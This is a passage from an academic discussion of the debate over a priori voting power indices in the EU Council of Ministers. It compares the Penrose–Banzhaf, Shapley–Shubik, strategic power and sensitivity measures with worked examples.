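The two pairs of defenders in the 1999 symposium also appealed to the veil, but they built different theories around it. Lane and Berg (1999), in *Relevance of Voting Power*, describe a constitution as a choice among rules for turning members' preferences into a collective decision without making anyone a dictator. They think cooperative game theory is the best way to analyse the consequences of those rules. Felsenthal and Machover agree with Lane and Berg's conclusion but think the pair weakened their case by trying to show that the assumptions of cooperative game theory are realistic for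 the Union. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure does not need those assumptions.

Holler and Widgrén (1999), in *Why Power Indices for Assessing European Union Decision-Making?*, use a distinction from the economics of contracts. A complete contract specifies what happens in every possible situation, and an incomplete one leaves some situations open. They argue that spatial models deal with complete contracts and power indices with incomplete ones. A treaty is incomplete because its signatories cannot list the bills on which their successors will vote. Holler and Widgrén therefore see the two approaches as compatible and discuss ways to combine them.

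### A benchmark for actual power

Felsenthal and Machover describe actual voting power as a superposition of two parts. A member has some power from the voting rule alone, and present preferences and alliances add to it or take away from it. A priori power is then a benchmark for judging how much those preferences and alliances matter, not a forecast of who will win the next vote.

They give no numerical example, but the critics' seven-member body, which needs five votes to pass a proposal, can serve as one. If the other six governments vote independently and at random, a government is pivotal with probability 15/64. Suppose instead that two of the six are certain to vote yes. The government is then pivotal if exactly two of the remaining four vote yes, which has probability 6/16, or 24/64. If the two are certain to vote no, all of the remaining four must vote yes, and the probability is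 1/16, or 4/64. Knowing how two governments will vote therefore raises the probability by 9/64 in the first case and lowers it by 11/64 in the second.

Such a comparison works only if both figures come from the same kind of model. Felsenthal and Machover therefore require any theory of actual power to give the a priori values when it includes no information about preferences. The strategic measure that Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed in the symposium meets this test under suitable assumptions. The a priori values depend on the assumption that every combination of votes is equally likely, which other writers have challenged.

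Felsenthal and Machover also use a priori power as a rough long-term estimate of actual power. A drafter chooses to ignore what governments want today, but nobody knows what they will want in twenty years or which subjects they will vote on. Felsenthal and Machover admit that an estimate made without this knowledge will contain errors, but they think it is the best available.

Pajala and Widgrén (2004) offer some support for this. They constructed three variants of the Banzhaf index that use empirical information and found that the averages converged towards the ordinary index. They infer that no ordering of the member states dominates across issues, which counts against the critics' view that the same governments are usually in the middle. The index may still be a poor guide to any one issue, because a state that is strong on farming and weak on tax can come out average.

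Officials who had worked in the Council objected that votes were often a formality because governments negotiated until they agreed. Felsenthal and Machover reply that these negotiations are like a series of informal polls, conducted with the majority rule in mind. A government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise before anyone votes. This is a good reason to think the rule matters, but it does not show that a government's influence in negotiations is proportional to its probability of being pivotal.

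### Power as influence and power as a prize

Felsenthal and Machover think all five papers in the symposium, to varying degrees, confused two meanings of voting power. I-power is a member's influence over whether a bill passes. P-power is a member's expected share of a prize that goes to the winning side.

| | I-power | P-power |
|---|---|---|
| What members want | The better policy | A share of the winners' prize |
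| Whom the result affects | Everyone, however they voted | The prize goes only to the winning side |
| Deals before the vote | Not needed | Necessary, and they must be binding |
| Secret voting | Makes no difference | Makes deals impossible to check |
| Total power | Depends on the rule | Always 1 |
| Branch of mathematics | Probability theory | Cooperative game theory |
| Main measure | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |

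James Coleman pointed out the difference in 1971. He thought the prize model suited a party convention choosing a candidate, because delegations that back the winner may receive jobs and favours. But most votes decide whether an organisation will do something, and the consequences cannot be divided among those who voted for it. Other researchers largely ignored him. Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker named the two notions in 1998, and Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, admits that he and Felsenthal had confused them in a paper three years earlier.

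Felsenthal and Machover blame the confusion partly on the neglect of Penrose, who had justified his measure by probability alone. Most researchers thought the subject began with Shapley and Shubik's 1954 paper, so they assumed that every index, including Banzhaf's later one, came from cooperative game theory. The political theorist Brian Barry even dismissed Banzhaf's index as a "gimmick" while proposing a measure of his own that was exactly half the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

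Most Council legislation fits I-power better. A directive on car emissions applies in every member state, including those that voted against it. Garrett and Tsebelis had made much the same point when they noted that the Council has no ministries to hand out, so the two sides agree about what governments in the Council are usually trying to do. Money is a partial exception, because governments can divide a budget among themselves.

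The distinction also leads Felsenthal and Machover to doubt the Shapley–Shubik index. Working out what share of a prize each member should expect requires a theory of bargaining, and no such theory is generally accepted for more than two players. Shapley avoided the problem by listing conditions a reasonable theory should satisfy and proving that only one formula satisfies them all. Felsenthal and Machover consider this justification vulnerable because other conditions that seem just as reasonable conflict with his. They suggest that researchers may eventually have to give up the index as a measure of any kind of a priori voting power.

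### The Mediterranean bloc

Garrett and Tsebelis had asked why governments would vote as a bloc if this reduced their power. Their example came from a 1995 study in which Lane and Mæland imagined Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal voting together in the fifteen-member Council. Garrett and Tsebelis reported that the four countries' separate Banzhaf indices added up to 0.332, while the bloc would have only 0.247. The sum should have been 0.322, but the error does not affect the argument.

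Lane and Mæland were measuring influence, but the Banzhaf index shows only each member's share of the total. A bloc's share can fall while its influence grows, because forming the bloc may also increase other members' influence. Lane and Mæland's question would make sense if power were a share of a prize, since four people who expect to receive £322 between them have no reason to join an arrangement that will pay them £247.

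The unscaled Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives the opposite result. The four countries' separate values add up to 0.325, less than the 0.355 the bloc would have. Felsenthal and Machover warn that this comparison does not show that the bloc is worthwhile either, because the sum has no clear meaning. Italy and Spain can both be pivotal in the same vote, and adding their probabilities counts that vote twice. In the seven-member body that needs five votes, the members' values add up to 105/64, which is more than 1 and so cannot be a probability.

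Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, suggest asking instead whether each country would have more influence inside the bloc than alone. Italy and Portugal would still sometimes disagree, so the bloc would need a rule for deciding how to vote. Portugal would then affect the Council's decision only if it was pivotal inside the bloc and the bloc was pivotal in the Council. These two events are independent, so one multiplies their probabilities:

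a country's influence through the bloc = (its power inside the bloc) × (the bloc's power in the Council).

Suppose that the bloc votes yes whenever at least three of its four members want it to. Each country is pivotal inside the bloc with probability 3/8, so its influence in the Council is 3/8 × 0.3555, or 0.1333. Alternatively, Italy and Spain could have two votes each inside the bloc and Greece and Portugal one each, with four votes needed:

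| Country | Voting alone | Bloc with three of four needed | Bloc with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.1129 | 0.1333 | 0.1777 |
| Spain | 0.0934 | 0.1333 | 0.1777 |
| Greece | 0.0594 | 0.1333 | 0.0889 |
| Portugal | 0.0594 | 0.1333 | 0.0889 |

All four gain under either rule. By Penrose's formula for success, Greece would get the result it wanted in about 53 per cent of random votes if it acted alone and in about 57 per cent under the three-of-four rule, even though it would sometimes have to vote against its own view.

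Other cases show how misleading the sums can be. Suppose six members have one vote each and four votes are needed. The voting power of three members adds up to 15/16 when they vote separately, but as a bloc they have only 14/16. Yet if they decide the bloc's vote by simple majority, each member's influence rises from 5/16 to 7/16. A bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg shows the opposite. Its power would be 0.1975, slightly more than its members' total of 0.1951, but no internal rule could leave all three at least as influential as before. Any rule that gave Germany enough power would leave the Netherlands with at most 0.049, compared with 0.059 when voting alone.

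Felsenthal and Machover also correct Lane and Mæland's figures for the countries outside the bloc. Those figures assume that the bloc votes yes half the time. Under the three-of-four rule, the bloc would vote yes in only 5 of the 16 ways its members can vote, which changes how often the other countries are pivotal.

This refutes the critics' argument that indices make blocs look irrational. But Felsenthal and Machover found that all seven of the blocs they checked from Lane and Mæland's scenarios, including one of the Nordic countries, the Benelux countries, Austria and Germany, would benefit every member. If blocs are so often advantageous, governments might be expected to form binding ones regularly, yet all seven were hypothetical. The explanation is probably that governments care which bills they have to support, and we can't say when the gain in influence is worth it without knowing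 their preferences.

### Connected coalitions and the no side

The same distinction bears on the critics' claim that only connected coalitions can form. Felsenthal and Machover say the right condition is convexity. In two dimensions, a coalition is convex if a rubber band stretched around its members' ideal points encloses no one else's. On a line, this is the same as being connected. Garrett and Tsebelis had used practically the same condition for two dimensions in 1996, so the more important correction is that the governments voting no must be connected too. This leaves only 12345 and 34567 as coalitions of exactly five.

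When governments vote on the merits of a bill, the same condition must hold for the yes and no sides, because governments choose both. One might apply it only to the yes side if the winners were forming a coalition to share a prize, since the losers would be whoever was left out.

Felsenthal and Machover do not calculate the resulting values, which are 2/10 for governments 3, 4 and 5 and 1/10 for the others. These values depend heavily on counting only yes voters as pivotal, but a no voter can be pivotal too. If governments 1 to 4 vote yes and the rest vote no, the bill is one vote short, and government 5, 6 or 7 could pass it by switching to yes. When all combinations of votes are possible, one can ignore these cases because each member is pivotal as often when voting no as when voting yes, but this is no longer true when some combinations are impossible.

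One can also ask which governments might realistically change their votes. In the coalition 12345, government 5 is the least enthusiastic supporter, so a small change to the bill would lose its vote first. If government 1 switched instead, it would be voting with 6 and 7 against everyone in between. The last column of the table counts only changes that leave both sides connected:

| Government | Only the yes side must be connected | Both sides must be connected | No voters counted too | Both sides still connected after the change |
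|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 1/10 | 2/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 1/10 | 2/16 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 2/10 | 3/16 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/15 | 2/10 | 2/16 | 0 |
| 5 | 3/15 | 2/10 | 3/16 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 2/15 | 1/10 | 2/16 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/15 | 1/10 | 2/16 | 0 |

Position still matters in every column, as the critics said. But in the last two columns, government 4, in the middle, has no more power than the governments at the extremes. Governments 3 and 5 have the advantage because their votes decide whether a proposal reaches five votes. This fits the critics' own account of the consultation procedure, in which the Commission had to satisfy government 3.

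### Holler's reply

Holler had proposed his own index, the public good index, in 1982. It counts only minimal winning coalitions, in which every member is pivotal, and scores each member by its share of all the memberships in those coalitions. Holler and Widgrén justified it by treating a successful bill as a public good, which each member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. In their account, only members of a minimal winning coalition enjoy it, so nobody can free-ride.

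Machover found this story incoherent, because if one member's enjoyment takes nothing away from the others, they have no reason to exclude anyone and nothing to bargain about. He also thought it wrong that the index can give a member with more votes a lower score. In a body whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed, the member with 20 votes scores 2/15 and each member with 15 votes scores 3/15.

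In his 2001 reply, Holler questioned whether arguing about the game-theoretical nature of the indices was useful, and he maintained that the public good index measures I-power. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the index counting only minimal coalitions. When France, Germany, Italy and Belgium voted yes in the Council of 1958, each of the three large states could defeat the bill by changing its vote. The index ignores this case because Belgium was unnecessary, which made the coalition non-minimal, even though three members had influence over the result.

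Holler makes a stronger case when he defends the permutation model, in which members join a coalition in random order, as a way to represent preferences behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose the seven governments are in a line but nobody knows their order. Supporters of a bill join from one end, and the fifth to join is pivotal. If every order is equally likely, each government has a 1/7 probability of being fifth, which is its Shapley–Shubik index. The same reasoning works when votes are unequal, and it does not involve a prize.

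Machover accepts that a related model, in which members' votes are highly correlated, produces the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. He calls the result a posteriori because the model assumes something about how members behave. But a model in which members vote independently also assumes something about how they behave, so the veil of ignorance alone does not determine which of the two indices a drafter should use.

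### Criticisms that remain

Behind the veil, a drafter does not know what governments want but does know who may make proposals, because the constitution specifies it. Napel and Widgrén, in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, also take a constitutional designer's a priori perspective. They analyse the strategies open to participants in the consultation procedure and get different power values from those of the traditional indices. The argument about fairness therefore does not justify leaving out the Commission. Felsenthal and Machover reply that several voting bodies can be combined in one model, and that the distribution of power within the Council is interesting in itself. The second point is reasonable as long as nobody presents the result as a measure of influence over European law.

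Rawls also allowed the people behind his veil to know general facts about society. A drafter might similarly know that rich and poor members will often disagree about money, but not which governments will be in office. Some such divisions last as long as a voting rule does. The defenders are right that governments' politics change, but this does not show that the interests of a small country, or of one that pays more into the budget than it receives, change as quickly.

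Choosing between rules sometimes requires considering how often members will agree. Machover compares simple majority and unanimity in a body of seven. A member is pivotal far more often under majority rule, and one that expects to agree with the others as often as not will prefer it. But a member that expects to be opposed to the others will sensibly prefer unanimity, since a veto protects it from decisions it expects to dislike. Machover calls this "the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome", after the British prime minister. If that member relied on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure alone, it would choose majority rule.

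The veil also does little to explain why governments agreed to a particular treaty. Negotiators know much about their own interests and usually try to serve them, so Garrett and Tsebelis can reasonably ask what policies each government expected from a rule. Felsenthal and Machover regard a priori power mainly as a tool for assessing rules and do not claim it describes how negotiators behave. Even for assessing rules, an index can show that Germany had about five times Luxembourg's a priori power in 1995, but a drafter needs a principle of fairness to judge whether that is too much or too little.

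## The middle position: indices that include preferences and strategy

Some researchers agreed with Garrett and Tsebelis that an index should account for preferences and for who makes the proposals, but still wanted a number for each member. They proposed predicting a procedure's outcome for many possible sets of preferences, instead of one, and then taking an average. A drafter could use this method without knowing what governments will want. The researchers disagreed about what to average. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt averaged how close the outcome comes to what a member wants, while Napel and Widgrén averaged how far a member can move the outcome.

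### Average distance from the outcome

Suppose that the Commission proposes a policy and all five governments in a small Council must accept it. The Commission gets its favourite policy if every government prefers that policy to the status quo. Government 2's ideal point may be close to the result and government 5's far away, but both have the same right to refuse. Government 2 is luckier than government 5 but has no more power, and on another bill they might change places. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt hoped to remove this kind of luck by averaging over many cases. To calculate their strategic power index, one would:

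1. draw the status quo and every player's ideal point at random;
2. find the equilibrium outcome, which is the policy that results when all players pursue their own interests and anticipate what the others will do;
3. measure the distance from that policy to each player's ideal point;
4. average these distances over all possible draws.

Even someone with no say will sometimes like the result. The index therefore compares each player with an outsider, whose ideal point varies over the same range but who takes no part in the decision:

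strategic power index of a player = (outsider's average distance − player's average distance) ÷ (outsider's average distance).

A player who always gets its favourite policy scores 1, and one who does no better than the outsider scores 0.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, give an example in which a proposal needs the support of A and at least one of B and C. The Banzhaf index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. But if only A can make an offer, it can play B and C off against each other, because it needs only one of them. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg assume that A then always gets its favourite among three evenly spaced policies. B and C end up 8/9 of a step from their favourites on average, the same as an outsider, so on their index A scores 1 and B and C score 0. The assumption favours A, since B and C could refuse the offer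 if they both preferred the status quo.

Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt (1999) applied the index to the consultation and cooperation procedures. They put all the players on a line and treated every position as equally likely, both for the ideal points and for the status quo. The scores changed with the procedure even when everything else stayed the same, unlike the scores of an index based on votes alone. The Parliament only advises under consultation, so on these assumptions it does no better than an outsider and scores 0.

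In the example above, the Commission and all five governments must agree, so the traditional indices give each a share of 1/6. The governments' shares add up to 5/6 for the Council, although neither the Council nor the Commission can pass anything without the other. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg call this an aggregation bias, because the calculation treats two separate bodies as one committee. It also leaves out the Commission's advantage in writing the text, which the governments in this model can only accept or reject.

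Garrett and Tsebelis thought the new index was an improvement but objected to treating extreme and moderate positions as equally likely for every government. Napel and Widgrén replied that the calculation was easy to repeat with more realistic probabilities. Their own, more serious objection was to what the index measures.

### When the index equals the Penrose–Banzhaf measure

Felsenthal and Machover asked what happens to the strategic power index behind a veil of ignorance. In their version, each member votes for a bill if it is closer than the status quo to the member's ideal point. The bill, the status quo and the ideal points are drawn independently, with every position equally likely.

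They also require the set of possible policies to be perfectly symmetric. It can be two points, the corners of a regular polygon or the points on a circle, for example. A line segment does not qualify, because policies in the middle are closer on average to the others than policies at the ends are.

In a symmetric space, a member is equally likely to be nearer to the bill or to the status quo. Each member therefore votes yes with probability 1/2, independently of the others, as in the Penrose–Banzhaf model. Let β be a member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure. For a randomly chosen ideal point, bill and status quo, let R be the average distance from the ideal point to the farther of the two options, and r the average distance to the nearer one.

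By Penrose's formula for success, the member is on the winning side with probability (1 + β)/2. It then gets the nearer option, and otherwise it gets the farther one:

member's average distance = (1 + β)/2 × r + (1 − β)/2 × R.

For an outsider β is 0, so the average distance is (R + r)/2. Putting both into the definition of the index gives

strategic power index = β × (R − r)/(R + r).

If there are only two possible policies, one of them is always the member's favourite, so r is 0 and the index equals β. If the possible policies are the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, the farther option is always 1 away from the member's favourite. The nearer option is the favourite itself in two-thirds of cases and 1 away in the rest, so r is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1/2. In the seven-member body that needs five votes, each government would have an index of 15/64 with two policies and 15/128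 with three. The multiplier is the same for every member, so it does not affect comparisons between them.

Felsenthal and Machover thought this result vindicated the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. It also gave them the connection they wanted between a priori and actual power, because a researcher could add information about preferences to the same model. But they warned that choosing the policy space and the probabilities is difficult and strongly affects the index's values. The index is also hard to work with mathematically outside the symmetric case.

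Napel and Widgrén objected that the theorem removes the strategy from the strategic power index. In the original index, the proposer considers what the others will accept, so the proposal depends on their ideal points. In Felsenthal and Machover's version, the bill is random and independent of everyone's ideal point, so the Commission can no longer choose a policy just inside the limit of what the pivotal government will accept.

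Schmidtchen and Steunenberg later made the same objection, although they welcomed the theorem as support for their index. A strategic proposer looks for a policy that it prefers to the status quo and that enough members will accept. If there is none, it proposes nothing.

The theorem also does not settle whether the index measures power. Napel and Widgrén point out that Douglas Rae's 1969 index openly measured success, the probability that the decision agrees with a member's vote. When votes are random and independent, this probability is (1 + β)/2, where β is the member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure. A measure of success can therefore be a rescaled Penrose–Banzhaf measure when preferences are random and still differ greatly from power when they are not.

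### Success without power

Napel and Widgrén illustrate that difference with three voters who choose between the policies −1, 0 and 1 by simple majority. The status quo is 0, and voter 1 always wants to keep it. Voters 2 and 3 are each equally likely to prefer any of the three policies, so there are nine equally likely cases:

| What voters 2 and 3 want | Cases | Outcome | Voter 1's distance | Voter 2's distance | Voter 3's distance |
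|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same change | 2 | That change | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite changes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only voter 2 wants a change | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only voter 3 wants a change | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither wants a change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voter 1's average distance is 2/9, compared with 4/9 for each of the others, so voter 1 has the highest strategic power index. Now suppose voter 1 loses its vote and a tie between the other two leaves the status quo in place. Voters 2 and 3 can still change policy only when they want the same change, so each of the nine cases has the same outcome as before. Voter 1 keeps the lowest average distance even though it can no longer affect the outcome.

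They also describe a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, and the others vote. The leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. If the brothers often enjoy the same things, the little brother will be happier on average with the group's choices than the boys who vote. Luxembourg was in a similar position in the Council of 1958. It had no voting power but often agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands.

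A member can also do worse than an outsider. Suppose that all members but one share an ideal point, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The last member always wants the mirror image, such as 0.2 when the others want 0.8. The majority always gets its way, so the last member's average distance from the outcome is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for an outsider. Its strategic power index is (1/3 − 1/2) ÷ 1/3, or −1/2. Napel and Widgrén think a negative value makes sense as a measure of success, because this member is less successful than an outsider, but it is harder to interpret as a measure of power.

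Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that the example with three voters is set up to favour voter 1. Their own method would vary the status quo and all three ideal points, which gives 81 cases instead of nine. Fixing the status quo and voter 1's ideal point at 0 makes voter 1 lucky, and the little brother is lucky in the same way. They maintain that the index can be negative only if someone mistakes luck for power, but they do not work through the case of the member who always wants the opposite.

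Their answer works for the calculation they recommend. If all ideal points are drawn independently from the same distribution, no player's preferences are luckier than another's, so only the rules can give a player a better average. But the index must then leave out any knowledge that Britain is usually isolated or that the Benelux countries usually agree. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg accept this when they call the index meaningless as a measure of power under Napel and Widgrén's assumptions. Yet they also recommend it as a single method for studying both a priori and a posteriori power, and studying a posteriori power requires such knowledge.

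### Power as the sensitivity of the outcome

Napel and Widgrén suggest measuring a player's power in a particular case by comparing the outcome with a "shadow outcome", the result if the player had acted differently or had a different ideal point (preferred outcome). The player's a posteriori power is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the ideal point. Averaging this over whatever is unknown, such as preferences, actions or even the procedure, gives a priori power.

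In their example, three voters choose a policy between 0 and 1 by simple majority, and all of them may make proposals. The outcome is the ideal point of the median voter, the one in the middle. Suppose that voters 2 and 3 are at 0.3 and 0.7:

| Voter 1's ideal point | Outcome | Outcome if voter 1 moves 0.01 to the right | Voter 1's power | Voter 1's distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
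| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |

With an ideal point of 0.28, voter 1 gets almost exactly what it wants but has no influence on the outcome. If its ideal point is 0.50 instead, the outcome follows every small change in its preferences. If all three ideal points are random, with every position equally likely, each voter is in the middle a third of the time, so its a priori power is 1/3.

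This approach also gives a sensible answer for the voter in the earlier example who always wanted 0. If that voter wanted 1 instead, the outcome would change in four of the nine cases if it had a vote and in none if it did not.

The older indices are special cases of the same method. Suppose someone always puts a bill to the vote, and the outcome is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. Changing a member's vote from yes to no changes the outcome by 1 if the member is pivotal and by 0 otherwise. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the average of these changes over every way the others can vote, with each way weighted equally.

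For the Shapley–Shubik index, the weight is instead (s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!, where s is the number of yes votes, including the member's own, and n is the number of members. In the seven-member body, this weight is 1/105 for each of the 15 cases in which a given member is pivotal, so its index is 15/105, or 1/7.

Napel and Widgrén can also include a proposer, which the older indices leave out. In another of their examples, the status quo is 0 and a proposer makes a single offer that four of five voters must accept. The pivotal voter is the one with the second-lowest ideal point, and it will accept any policy up to twice that point. If this voter is at 0.2 and the proposer is at 0.8, the proposer offers 0.4. If the voter moves to 0.21, the offer rises to 0.42, so the voter has a power of 2. The proposer has a power of 0 because small changes in its own ideal point don't affect the offer. If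 the pivotal voter is at 0.5, the proposer gets its favourite policy of 0.8 and has a power of 1.

Averaging over all positions between 0 and 1 gives the values in the middle column. The last column shows the strategic power index under the same assumptions, with the status quo still fixed at 0:

| Player | Sensitivity of the outcome | Strategic power index |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.625 | 0.653 |
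| Each voter | 0.150 | 0.092 |

The proposer is far ahead on both measures, as Garrett and Tsebelis would expect. But Napel and Widgrén calculate that the five voters have a combined power of 0.75, slightly more than the proposer's.

A member can score high on the sensitivity measure without benefiting from its influence. When the pivotal voter is at 0.2 and the outcome is 0.4, the voter is as far from the new policy as it was from the status quo, so it gains nothing from the decision, yet its measured power is 2. If the voter moves to 0.21, the outcome moves twice as far, to 0.42, and ends up slightly further from the voter's ideal point. A drafter who wants members to be satisfied with the results would therefore need to look at success as well.

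The result also depends on which changes the researcher considers. In the median example, a small move by voter 1 from 0.10 has no effect, but a move to 0.90 would shift the outcome from 0.3 to 0.7. Napel and Widgrén list several versions of their measure, for small and large changes and for actions and preferences, without choosing between them. If there is more than one policy dimension, the researcher must also choose which direction to move the ideal point.

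### Whether an ability can depend on preferences

Braham and Holler opposed both new approaches. Their argument starts from the meaning of "power". Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, defines power as the ability to force an outcome and success as getting what one wants. A slave who always wants what his master wants is always successful but may have no power.

Braham and Holler conclude that power depends only on the game form, which specifies what each player can do and what follows from each combination of actions. A game also includes the players' preferences, which Braham and Holler argue have no place in a measure of power. They call this claim the "Core Theorem of the Measurement of Power" but concede, as Schmidtchen and Steunenberg note, that it is not a theorem in the formal sense. If power is a player's ability to affect an outcome, a measure of it must not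 refer to whether the player wants to affect it. People may be able to do things they do not want to do, and they keep an ability when they are not using it.

This directly answers the critics' argument about connected coalitions. Government 5 may never want to vote against a proposal that governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 support, but it is still able to. Braham and Holler admit it seems natural to leave out such coalitions, but they think doing so confuses being unwilling with being unable.

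Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns possible outcomes and not how much a player enjoys them. They use preferences to work out which outcomes a player can bring about when the others pursue their own aims. A government may be free to propose any policy, but if the others will reject all but two, it can choose only between those two. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure cannot take this into account. It treats governments like machine parts, which do not anticipate what others will do, and Napel and Widgrén note that engineers use the same formula to calculate how much a machine's reliability depends on each part.

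A player's own preferences can also matter, because others respond to them. Napel and Widgrén give the example of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, who could do more with his country's oil money after he changed his policy and the United States responded. In the Council, the pivotal government's preferences likewise affect which proposals the Commission makes.

Napel and Widgrén also question the line that Braham and Holler draw between preferences and other constraints. They say Braham and Holler would remove an option from the game form if a phobia prevented someone from choosing it, but not if the person merely disliked it. Someone with severe claustrophobia would then be unable to take the lift, while someone who always takes the stairs for exercise would be able to. There is no sharp boundary between strong dislike and phobia, so Napel and Widgrén prefer to weight each possibility by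 how likely it is.

Such weights are necessary for measuring how much power someone has. Plutonium and the xenon isotope that hospitals use in lung scans can both cause cancer, but plutonium is far more dangerous. Similarly, we can know that two governments are both able to change some decisions without knowing which has more power. Braham and Holler have to combine the cases in which a member is pivotal into a single number, and treating them all as equally likely is also a choice of weights.

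The two sides disagree less than they seem to. As worded, Braham and Holler's claim excludes only the preferences of the player whose power is being measured. In the median example, one could meet this condition by measuring the whole range over which voter 1 can move the outcome. With the others at 0.3 and 0.7, this range is 0.4 wherever voter 1's own ideal point is. If all positions are equally likely, the average range is 1/3, the same as the average power measured from small changes in voter 1's preferences. Leaving out a voter's own preferences therefore changes the power measured for particular positions, but not a priori power in this example.

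Napel and Widgrén accept that a player's own preferences do not matter when nobody responds to them, as in a general election where the parties have already fixed their programmes. The objection is much stronger against the strategic power index, which measures how far the outcome is from what the player wants.

### The case for measuring success

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg answered in 2011 that "power" has no single true meaning and that researchers should choose whichever definition helps with their question. They asked why anyone should care what a player can do if doing it would never be rational. They defined power as the ability to get what one wants, which makes success central to the index. The index's stated aim in 1999, however, was to isolate a player's ability to make a difference to the outcome.

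Their main example is a vote by three legislators on raising their own pay. Each wants the raise but would prefer to vote against it, because voters at home will disapprove. Two votes are enough to pass it, and the legislators vote one after another. The first votes against, knowing that the other two will then have to vote in favour to get the raise. All three get the money, but only the last two get the blame. A traditional index gives all three the same power, but anyone choosing a seat would want to vote first.

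The example shows that a legislator can benefit from voting first. But the first legislator has no influence on whether the raise passes. If this legislator voted in favour, the second would vote against and the third in favour, so the raise would pass anyway. Voting first only determines who takes the blame. One can call this advantage power, but it differs from the influence that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure describes.

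Schmidtchen and Steunenberg also cite work by Annick Laruelle and colleagues, who distinguish committees that bargain from committees that can only accept or reject others' proposals. Laruelle and colleagues argue that success is a better basis than influence for choosing a voting rule for the second kind. This shifts the argument from the meaning of a word to what members of such a committee should want from its rules.

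If members vote independently and at random, ranking them by success gives the same order as ranking them by the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. The choice of measure matters when some members regularly agree with the majority, because a drafter who wanted equal success would have to give those members fewer votes than members who are often isolated.

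## Whether assuming ignorance is neutral

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure represents ignorance about future governments by treating every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. In their second 1999 paper, Garrett and Tsebelis argued that this assumption is not neutral. Users of the indices assign equal probability to each possible state of the world, so their results depend heavily on how they define those states. Garrett and Tsebelis concluded that advice based on the indices rests on the analyst's questionable assumptions.

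### Two ways to know nothing

We can check the objection on the seven-member body that needs five votes. One way to divide the possibilities is to treat all 128 combinations of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. A proposal then passes in 22.7 per cent of cases, and each member is pivotal in 23.4 per cent.

Another way is to list only the possible numbers of yes votes. There are eight, from zero to seven, and someone who knows nothing about the bill might give each a probability of 1/8. Three of them are enough to pass the bill, so the probability of passing is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent.

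This second assumption fits a simple story about voting. Suppose that every member votes yes with the same probability p, which is high for popular bills and low for unpopular ones. Nobody knows p, so one treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each of the 15 combinations of the others' votes that make a member pivotal has four yes votes and two no votes, so its probability is p⁴(1 − p)². Averaging over p gives

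probability of being pivotal = ∫₀¹ 15p⁴(1 − p)² dp = 15 × (4! × 2!)/7! = 1/7.

This is 14.3 per cent, which is also each member's Shapley–Shubik index. The same calculation for all seven members gives every possible number of yes votes, from zero to seven, a probability of 1/8.

The two assumptions also give different answers about the effect of changing the threshold:

| Votes needed, of 7 | Passes, independent votes | Passes, shared p | Member pivotal, independent votes | Member pivotal, shared p |
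|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 31.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 22.7% | 37.5% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 6.3% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 14.3% |

Moving from five votes to unanimity makes a proposal 29 times less likely to pass if votes are independent, but only three times less likely if members share the same unknown probability of voting yes.

The gap between the two estimates widens as a body grows, even if the required share of votes stays at five-sevenths. With 28 members and 20 votes needed, a proposal has a 1.8 per cent chance of passing under independent voting and a 31.0 per cent chance under a shared p. An analyst who assumed independent voting would therefore warn that enlargement had left the body almost unable to pass proposals, while one who assumed a shared p would find that it had made little difference.

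Under both assumptions, each member votes yes half the time on average, but the members' votes are related differently. Two members agree in half of all votes if they vote independently and in two-thirds if they share p. If six members have voted yes, the seventh will do so with probability 1/2 in the first case and 7/8 in the second. Treating all combinations as equally likely therefore means claiming that knowing how some members voted tells us nothing about how the rest will vote.

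Not knowing p does not settle the matter either. If each member has its own unknown p, unrelated to the others', the averages are the same as for coin tosses. An analyst has to decide whether the members share a single p, and the voting rule contains no information about that.

In 2001, Felsenthal and Machover accepted a similar point about the strategic power index. They required the policy space to be symmetric because its shape also carries information.

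### Albert's charge of measurement without theory

The economist Max Albert (2003) made a broader attack in *The Voting Power Approach: Measurement without Theory*, published in *European Union Politics*. He argued that a theory in political science should have implications that observation could prove false, and that the theory of power indices has none. He considered it a branch of probability theory that political scientists could safely ignore.

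He also rejected the principle of insufficient reason, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. Like Garrett and Tsebelis, he pointed out that we can apply the rule in more than one way. We could treat every combination of votes as equally likely, or every number of yes votes, and he thought that choosing between them was "a matter of taste" if we know nothing about the voters.

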